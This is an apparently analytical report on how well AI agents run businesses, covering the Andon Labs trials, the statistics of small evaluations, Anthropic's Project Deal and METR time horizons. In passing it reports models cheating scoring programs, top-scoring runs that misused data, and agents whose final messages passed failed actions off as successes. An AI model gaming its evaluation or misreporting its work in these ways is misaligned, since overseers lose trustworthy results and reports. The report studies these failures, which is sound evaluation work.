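In all these trials, agents were good at opening a business. They obtained permits, set up accounts, built websites, wrote job adverts and interviewed applicants. This is progress over earlier agents that couldn't get past a sign-up form, and it would save the owner of a small firm weeks of work.

These tasks have a clear end, and somebody else usually notices a bad attempt. A permit office returns an incomplete form, and a payment company rejects a wrong account number. Ordering bread, by contrast, never ends, and nobody complains about a forgotten order until the shelf is empty. The worst failures were in ongoing work like this. Mona kept misjudging its stock, and Luna left a staffing problem unaddressed until a person prompted it. Bottleneck Labs' agents had nobody telling them what to do next and were mostly idle.

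The agents had even more trouble finding demand. All 12 sales in MMM-Bench came through paid Google adverts, which cost more than the sales brought in. Andon Market had plenty of passers-by, but it stocked things that few of them wanted. Vending-Bench 2 doesn't test this skill much, because the machine already has a location and a stream of customers.

There is less evidence on pricing. The worst examples, such as the $50,000 of credit, come from the 2025 vending machines. Andon Labs described Gemini as easy to fool when it ran the café, but the café's known losses came mainly from buying too much rather than charging too little.

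Purchasing and staffing departments spend most of their time on recurring work and little on opening accounts. A forecaster impressed by how quickly Mona opened a café could easily underestimate how long it will be before an agent can run such a department.

### Would people have made a profit?

None of these trials had a human comparison group, so the losses alone can't show that agents are worse than people at running a business. New businesses run by people also often lose money at first, because they have to pay for things like permits and equipment before they sell anything. A person given $1,000 and 77 hours to invent a company, build it and find customers would probably lose money too.

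The closest thing to a human benchmark in MMM-Bench is the conversion rate of about 4% that Faisal gives as typical for businesses run by people. Fable's rate was 1.7%. At 4%, the same 650 clicks would have produced 26 sales. If those sales had the same average value of $63 and cost nothing extra to deliver, Fable's five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 and lost only about $70 in total. This gives some support to Andon Labs' conclusion that models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. But the typical rate presumably includes established shops with reviews and returning customers, so a person with a three-day-old website might not have reached 4% either.

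Andon Labs could run a proper comparison for about $11,000 in wages by giving 15 people the same starting money, tools and rules, and paying them $30 an hour for three eight-hour days. Some of them would probably make money from an idea they already had, and others might decide, like Astra, to spend almost nothing.

The agent's performance is harder to judge at the café because the same café can't be opened twice. Andon Labs could make a rough comparison by having a human manager and an agent take turns of a month or two each, or by comparing the café's accounts with those of new cafés nearby. Mona also had help that most new cafés don't get, since journalists came from around the world and some customers came for the novelty.

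We don't know how much money a person would have made, but that matters much less when judging the agents' specific mistakes. Human managers also over-order and put off difficult conversations. Few would place ten orders with the same supplier in two days or forget a policy they had written themselves, so these errors are good evidence of particular weaknesses.

### What the organiser stands to gain

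Barmann describes Andon Market as having no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it. Andon Labs does have a product to market, Pion, which is the software it uses to run its own businesses. In September 2026 it opened a waiting list for Pion so that other companies can hand their operations over to agents. The MMM-Bench businesses also ran on Pion, so that trial is partly a demonstration of the product.

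The company gives other reasons. Hanna Petersson told AFP that AI will be a big part of the job market and that Andon Labs wants to find out beforehand what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). The company studied the dismissal for the same reason. Lukas Petersson worries that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and that people may not want such models as bosses. Andon Labs also presents Pion as a way to run experiments in many more fields than it could manage itself.

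These motives can coexist, and the commercial one could bias the results in either direction. A company selling software for AI-run businesses would like its agents to succeed, but failures such as the exploding eggs get more press coverage than a café that breaks even. The reported losses are fairly trustworthy, because a seller has little reason to invent them and visiting journalists saw the empty shop and the missing buns. The claim that models are "getting close" deserves more suspicion, because customers on the waiting list would like to hear it.

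Andon Labs' control over its trials is a bigger problem than false figures. The company decides when to step in, when to change the model, which incidents to write up and when a trial ends. It could reduce this problem by publishing complete logs of its agents' actions and every human intervention, and by fixing the end date and the measure of success before a business opens. An outside evaluator with no stake in sales of Pion could also run the next trial on it.

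## How many trials does it take to tell two models apart?

Andon Labs ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in MMM-Bench, its 77-hour trial of online businesses, because Astra's five businesses lost the least on average. Whether Astra would come first again depends on how much a single model's results vary between businesses. The published figures are good evidence that Astra loses less than Gemini 4 Neon, but they are not enough to tell whether it loses less than Claude Fable 5.2.

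### Mean, spread and standard error

The standard deviation measures how far a typical result lies from the average. Fable's average was −$202.60. We square each business's distance from that average and add the squares to get about 116,900. Dividing by four (one less than the number of businesses) and taking the square root gives $171.

The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary if Andon Labs repeated the trial with new businesses. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of businesses, so for Fable it is $171 / √5, or about $76.

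| Model | Profit of each business ($) | Average | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −18, −30, −81, −254, −64 | −$89 | $95 | $43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −177, −95, −104, −503, −134 | −$203 | $171 | $76 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −303, −130, −273, −311, −265 | −$256 | $73 | $33 |

A gap between two averages has a standard error too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models tested separately:

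SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The standard error of the gap between Astra and Fable is √(42.7² + 76.5²), or about $88. The gap itself is $113, or 1.3 standard errors. Astra and Neon are $167 apart with a standard error of $54, a gap of 3.1 standard errors. A gap usually needs to be about two standard errors to be treated as more than luck, and somewhat more when the samples are this small.

We can check this without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. We pool the ten results for Astra and Fable and divide them into two groups of five in every possible way. Of the 252 ways, 64 produce a gap of at least $113 in either direction, so luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. For Astra and Neon, only four of the 252 ways (1.6%) produce a gap as large as the real one. But three models make three pairs, so the chance that luck would make at least one pair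 look this different could be nearly 5%.

Without Fable's funeral programmes business, which lost $503, the gap between Astra and Fable shrinks from $113 to $38. But there is no good reason to leave that business out, since an owner would have lost the money. Dropping each model's worst business instead gives a gap of $79, which is 3.4 standard errors because the remaining results are so similar. Evaluators should decide how to treat extreme results before they see them, because the choice of which results to drop can make the two models look nearly equal or make Astra look clearly better.

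Standard errors are unreliable in samples this small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual method typically produces error bars that are much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. That method puts the 95% range at 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. With five results, a standard correction raises the multiplier to 2.78, which puts the 95% range for Fable's true average between a loss of $415 and a profit of $10. Even this correction assumes that results cluster evenly around the average, and one loss of $503 makes that doubtful.

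### How many businesses would be enough?

To plan a better trial, an evaluator has to choose the smallest gap worth detecting, *d*, and how often the trial should detect it. For two models with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the number of businesses each model needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size *d*. For a gap of $113 and the figures for Astra and Fable, *n* is 23.5, so each model would need 24 businesses. A 90% chance of detection would require 32 per model. With five businesses per model, MMM-Bench had at most about a one-in-four chance of detecting a gap of this size.

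Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of businesses needed to tell them apart. Fable and Neon are $54 apart, so separating them would take about 94 businesses per model. All of these figures are rough because they depend on standard deviations from five businesses. Another business as bad as the funeral one would raise them considerably.

The 15 businesses lost an average of $183 each. At that rate, 72 businesses (24 for each of three models) would lose about $13,000, and there would also be fees for running the models, so money isn't really the obstacle to a larger trial.

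Pairing the results would reduce the number of trials needed. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because some questions are hard for every model and that shared difficulty cancels out. Andon Labs could likewise give every model the same list of business ideas. If two models' results on the same idea had a correlation of 0.5, detecting the $113 gap would take about 14 businesses per model instead of 24. The trial would then be a better test of whether a model can run a business, but it would no longer test whether the model can think of a good one.

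A few runs can easily mislead an evaluator comparing two models. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 on its first two attempts and 0.70 on its third. An evaluator who saw only one attempt from each model could have ranked either one far ahead, depending on whether it was the first attempt or the third.

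*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured this more thoroughly, running each of six combinations of agent software and model 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. A typical combination varied more from run to run than the six averages differed from each other. When the researchers compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the combinations apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

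Switching to a larger model raised the average score by 7.1 standard errors, so the improvement was almost certainly real. Yet if one run of each model were compared, the smaller model would still win 28% of the time. A business owner gets only one run, so the model that is better on average may still do worse in a particular shop.

Testing agents on many tasks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a test of 500 programming tasks. The same agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass through the test, even when they used settings meant to make the models' output as predictable as possible. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that, by the paper's calculations, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes through the whole test, and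 detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

### Five runs of one simulation are not five markets

Each Vending-Bench 2 score comes from five runs in the same simulated world, with the same rules for customers and suppliers. The runs show how much an agent's results vary in that world, but not how its results would change in another one.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the mathematics for agents that attempt several tasks several times each. If we treat each market as a task, the formula is

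SE² = V(market) / M + V(run) / (M × N)

*M* is the number of markets and *N* is the number of runs in each. V(market) is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) between markets, and V(run) is the variance between runs in the same market. More runs per market reduce only the second term, while more markets reduce both.

If the $1,074 margin that Andon Labs gives for GPT-6 Astra is a standard error, the model's individual runs vary by about $2,400. Nobody has published how much its profits would vary between different markets, so suppose the figure is $3,000. The standard error of its average profit, as an estimate for markets in general, would then be:

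| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One market, five runs | $3,190 |
| One market, unlimited runs | $3,000 |
| Five markets, one run in each | $1,720 |

Spreading the same number of runs across five different markets would almost halve the error. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, an agent attempts each of 20 tasks 20 times. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 0.025, but the correct figure is 0.073, about 2.9 times as large.

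Comparing two models is easier than estimating one model's profit, because an unusually favorable market helps both. But a market may suit one model better than the other. When Andon Labs added competitors to its vending simulation, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 swapped places in the ranking. Running the original version more times would not have revealed this.

The MMM-Bench businesses were more varied, since the agents invented 15 different ones, but all 15 traded during the same few days and relied on the same advertising platform. Faisal calls the market "holiday-skewed", and one of Fable's businesses was called Santa Picked Up. Even 24 businesses per model would be weak evidence of which model would win in February if they all opened in the same week of December.

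### What a few clean runs say about disasters

An owner may care more about the chance that an agent bankrupts the shop than about its average profit. If the agent's true chance of bankruptcy in each run is *p*, its chance of completing five runs without going bankrupt is (1 − p)⁵. That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches 45%, so after five runs without a bankruptcy, the true rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

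| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

When none of 30 or more runs has failed, statisticians use the rule of three, which divides three by the number of runs to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. The ordinary standard error is not useful in this case because it is zero whenever there are no failures, even after only five runs. Milletarì and Kundu warn against taking that zero to mean that the agent can never fail.

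A chain with 50 branches and a 1% chance of disaster per branch per week would have one disaster every two weeks on average, though the same rate may sound acceptable for one shop. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 300 weeks of trading without a disaster. The chain could collect these in six weeks by running all 50 branches at once, but only if the branches fail independently, which is unlikely when they all use the same model.

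Small samples can miss even common failures. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to increase its net worth in two of its five runs. If its true failure rate was 40%, three runs would have had a 22% chance of including no failures.

### Project Deal, a better-designed small trial

Good design can make a small trial much more informative. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and made deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

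Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants answered a survey before learning which version was real or how the versions differed. They then exchanged the goods traded in the real version, one of the two all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

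Without random assignment, differences in how desirable people's items were would have confounded the comparison. Some people also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results with each model, a pairing that MMM-Bench lacked.

People completed an average of 2.07 more deals with Opus, the stronger model, than with Haiku. That is a large advantage, since the average participant in the real market made about 5.4 deals, counting each deal once for each of the two people involved. If the models were equally good, a difference that big would occur in only about one in 1,000 trials.

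Opus also got better prices. In the two mixed markets, 44 items were sold once by each model, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Using all four markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is substantial given the median price of $12. Opus also seemed about seven percentage points more likely to sell any given item, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

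Instructions about how to bargain made no clear difference. Some people asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to haggle hard. Sellers who told their agents to haggle hard got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices. Buyers who did the same didn't pay less. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

The participants with weaker agents also failed to notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale where 4 was perfectly even, participants gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku an average of 4.06. Among 28 people who had used both models, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. But a comparison with only 28 people would probably miss a moderate preference. Even if 70% of people preferred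 Opus's results, it would detect that only about half the time.

If customers can't tell a good agent from a worse one, their satisfaction is a poor measure of ability. An evaluator who had only surveyed the participants would have concluded that the two models were equally good.

Part of Opus's advantage may have come at the expense of Haiku's users, since the agents were competing for the same goods. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199. So a trial can show that a model beats a weaker rival without showing that a market where everyone uses that model produces more deals.

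Project Deal was limited to volunteers from one AI company, who traded small items with colleagues for a week, and nobody set out to deceive the agents. It tested only bargaining, which is one part of purchasing or sales. It also compared a large model with a small one from the same developer and period, so it can't show how fast successive models are improving. Anthropic could measure that by repeating the market with a newer model and running Opus 4.5 again with the same participants.

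### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate also hides whether an agent can do the same job again tomorrow. Evaluators use two measures for this. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. For an agent that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ  and  pass^k = pᵏ

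An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five.

The first measure suits work where someone can compare several attempts and keep the best, such as writing an advert. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three attempts reliably improved the result, even though three attempts were too few to show which agent was better. They had to reject rule-breaking attempts first, because the seven highest scores in their main experiment all came from runs that misused the data.

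A shop can't repeat a week three times and keep the most profitable result. An agent that runs payroll correctly 95% of the time has only a 54% chance of getting through a year of monthly payrolls without a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on how much autonomy it has. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when its output is final.

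*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to software. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and an attempt counted as a success only if it left the company's records exactly as they should be. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. The gap between the models was about nine percentage points on average success and 30 on consistent success, so comparing only the averages would greatly understate how much more dependable Opus is.

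If Opus had a 66.5% chance of completing each task, it would almost never have completed one 20 times in a row. Its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks, so an employer could give it the tasks it always completes and keep the rest for people. Some caution is still necessary, because 20 successes in a row on one task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and the simulated customers in this test were cooperative.

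Retrying helps only if somebody notices the failure. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally, after the agent had made valid changes to the records. About 80% of failures involved trouble with tools. Some agents carried on as if a failed action had worked, so a manager reading the agent's final message might see nothing wrong.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found inconsistency to be common. It tested many agent set-ups on four tasks, and 42% of the set-up and task combinations finished in some runs but not in others. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to attempt a task. Recent models still earn steadier profits on Vending-Bench 2, perhaps because a year's profit adds up thousands of decisions, so many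 small inconsistencies can cancel out.

For a forecaster, occasional success may be an early sign of what a model could learn to do reliably. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, completed 89% of Li and colleagues' tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% every time. Further training on business tasks raised its average success from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found that the two versions could complete almost the same number of tasks at least once in 20 attempts. Training had mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already complete occasionally. They warn, however, that a high pass@k (the share of tasks completed at least once in k attempts) doesn't predict how well a model will perform after training, or set a limit on it.

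## Does the length of task a model can finish predict how well it runs a business?

The best-known single measure of how large a job an AI agent can manage is the time horizon, which describes a model's ability by how long its tasks would take a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). By November 2026, the strongest models had a horizon of about a working week. This is good evidence that they can do much longer software jobs than before, but much weaker evidence of when they could run a shop.

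### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.

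Each model then attempts every task, typically six or eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated the scoring program.

Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR assumes that the success rate follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, when plotted against the logarithm of human time. The formula that METR uses is equivalent to

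p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Fitting the formula to the model's results gives *h* and β.

For an invented model with *h* = 2 hours and β = 1, the curve gives:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
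|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 32 hours | 6% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Real curves are often flatter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over an hour, which implies a β of about 0.6.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success can also be far from even on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

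### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold per year. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth per year.

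The working week is a rounded figure, and Faisal gives no margin of error for it. Most of the human times in the new set are also estimates, because timing people on such long tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it. When METR compared earlier estimates with real timings, it concluded that about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 40 hours could therefore take 10 hours or 160. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but consistently overestimating long tasks would make every strong model look better than it is.

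METR needed new tasks because the strongest models could complete nearly all of the old ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, only 31 of which took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and no task was much longer than 30 hours. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, evaluators need many tasks that it usually fails. Once a model solves many of the hardest tasks, the results no longer put a firm upper limit on its horizon.

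Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. After correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves, METR now puts Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

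Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very easy tasks raised its 50% horizon because of how they changed the shape of the fitted curve. METR recalculated the horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record is better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the new curve was steeper and crossed 50% sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

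### The growth rate is more certain than the horizon

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

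This mostly affects older models, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that there could be another flat stretch among longer tasks. If one-week and one-month tasks were about equally hard, a small improvement could quadruple a model's horizon, and a forecaster could easily mistake the improvement for a breakthrough.

A second check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), came out in late November and allows for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

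If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, but the growth rate is unaffected. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach any given horizon just over four months earlier than METR's estimates imply. This matters little to a forecaster looking several years ahead. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the estimated growth rate could be wrong too.

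The choice of tasks affects the growth rate more. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the tasks were the same and both sets were mainly software work. A set of tasks drawn from shops and offices could easily give a very different growth rate.

### Would a shop have the same horizon?

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program usually scores the result. METR also rates how messy each task is, using 16 features that make real work harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and they also scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

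The older tasks also involved no interaction with another person, as one of the original paper's main authors explains in a post for METR. It's therefore unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. This matters a great deal for a shop, where the agent has to deal with customers, suppliers and staff every day.

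Horizons also vary by type of work. The same post reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. If that ratio still held, a model with a 40-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 24 to 60 minutes for screen-based work.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 longer computer tasks, supports the idea that screen-based work is much harder for models. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the shortest tasks, which take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the 17 that take 163 minutes or more. The scoring is strict, since one missed checkpoint counts as a failure, but an agent that orders from suppliers' websites also has to get nearly every step right. Giving the agent a direct software connection to its suppliers would avoid much of the problem.

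A more basic problem is that the time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks. Mona, the Stockholm café agent, could obtain permits, which can take a person a long time, but it also bought eggs it had no stove to cook, a mistake a person could avoid in seconds. If success at such work has little to do with length, an owner couldn't use a single time horizon for running a café to work out which jobs the agent can do.

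It is also unclear how long a task running a business is. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work. Running a shop falls between many short tasks and one long one. Each order may take only a few minutes, but how much to buy depends on what the agent bought and sold before.

The definition of success matters too. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 would take a person an estimated 27 hours. The best models comfortably finish the year with a profit, but they earn far less than Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could. Someone has to decide how much profit is enough for a business to count as a success, whereas METR's tasks come with a pass mark.

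Horizons and vending profits have at least risen together. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours (measured on the new tasks) is more than three times as long as Claude Opus 4.6's, and Astra finished the simulated year with nearly twice as much money. But newer models do better on most tests, so this is weak evidence that one result predicts the other. A better test would compare ten models released at about the same time to see whether those with longer horizons also earned more.

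### How reliable is an agent with a 40-hour horizon?

Few owners would accept an agent that fails half the time. To estimate what a 50% horizon implies about more dependable work, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, measured in human time. For an agent with a 50% horizon of *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

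p = 0.5^(t / h)

With a 40-hour horizon, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task and a 25% chance of completing an 80-hour one. To find the longest task that it completes 99% of the time, we solve 0.99 = 0.5^(t / 40):

t = 40 × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.58 hours

An owner who will accept at most one failure in 100 jobs could only trust an agent that can sometimes do a week's work with jobs of about 35 minutes.

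Agents can repair their mistakes. The 40-hour figure already includes any repairs they made during the test, so we can't count those again, but repairs can change how failures are spread over time. Suppose an agent can recover from its first serious error, and only the second ruins the job. Short jobs are then safer than Ord's model implies, because two serious errors rarely happen in a short time. With the same 40-hour horizon, the agent would complete 3.5-hour tasks 99% of the time.

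METR's logistic curve gives a much more pessimistic answer. The table compares the three assumptions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours:

| Success rate needed | Constant failure rate | Second error ruins the job | Logistic curve with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 19.6 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 12.7 hours | 1 hour |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 3.5 hours | 1 minute |

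The estimated 99% horizon ranges from one minute to 3.5 hours, depending almost entirely on which curve we choose. We can't tell from the existing data which curve is right. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the test, even a perfect agent would succeed only 98% of the time and would appear to have no 99% horizon.

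There is a little more evidence at 80% reliability. If Opus 4.6 failed at a constant rate, its 12-hour horizon at 50% would imply a 3.9-hour horizon at 80%, far above the hour or so that METR's curve gave. But when METR removed the failures on very short tasks, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to a little over two, fairly close to the 2.9 hours that a constant rate predicts. Ord's model may therefore be a reasonable approximation at moderate levels of reliability.

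These comparisons are between tasks of different lengths, so they don't directly show when an agent fails within a single long task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tries to study this using METR's repeated runs and a separate experiment that tracks individual steps. The experiment covered only two open models on one family of non-agentic tasks. To apply its results to time horizons, researchers would also need to know how the number of steps relates to the time a person would take.

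A second reason for optimism is that failures on METR's tasks are concentrated in particular tasks, as they were on the business tasks that Li and colleagues tested. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. An agent may therefore be dependable at some long jobs even if its average success rate at that length is only 50%, though six successes in six attempts would be too few to confirm it.

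METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. A shop that insisted on a 99% success rate for half an hour of varied work might therefore be holding its agent to a higher standard than its staff. But METR's post suggests that tasks where failure is costly and hard to detect may need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth handing to an agent.

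METR also expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. Under Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is always about 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a difference of roughly six doublings. If horizons continued to double every 3.6 months, models would be able to do a week's work with 99% reliability about 22 months after they could do it with 50% reliability.

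### Work that is hard to check

METR's November update also included a few tasks that call for judgement and have no answer that a program can check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

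Models have made some progress on tasks that require judgement. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to estimate a growth rate, so nobody knows whether judgement is improving nearly as fast as software skills.

One likely cause of the gap is how developers train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works best when a program can check the answer quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

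The AI companies' own staff seem to get much less from the models than METR's chart would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares published data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with estimates based on METR's trend. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons as about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The METR-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. Those estimates are themselves uncertain, because Naam derived them from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, not from METR's direct measurements. But the gap is so large that moderate errors wouldn't remove it. Epoch AI found a similar shortfall in its own office, where none of six models met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

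If the horizon on real work were always 1/33 of the horizon on METR's tasks, it would reach any given length about 18 months later, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and a forecaster can't correct for it with a fixed number of months.

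A business includes both kinds of work. A buyer learns within days whether the goods arrived and what they cost, but a manager may need months to find out whether a new employee was a good choice. Quick feedback doesn't guarantee good performance, since Mona kept ordering the wrong amount of bread even though the result was obvious by lunchtime. But it makes a skill easier to train, because a developer can simulate thousands of bread orders and reward the agent for getting them right. Agents will therefore probably become good at routine purchasing well before hiring.

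## Do results on single office tasks add up to running a department?

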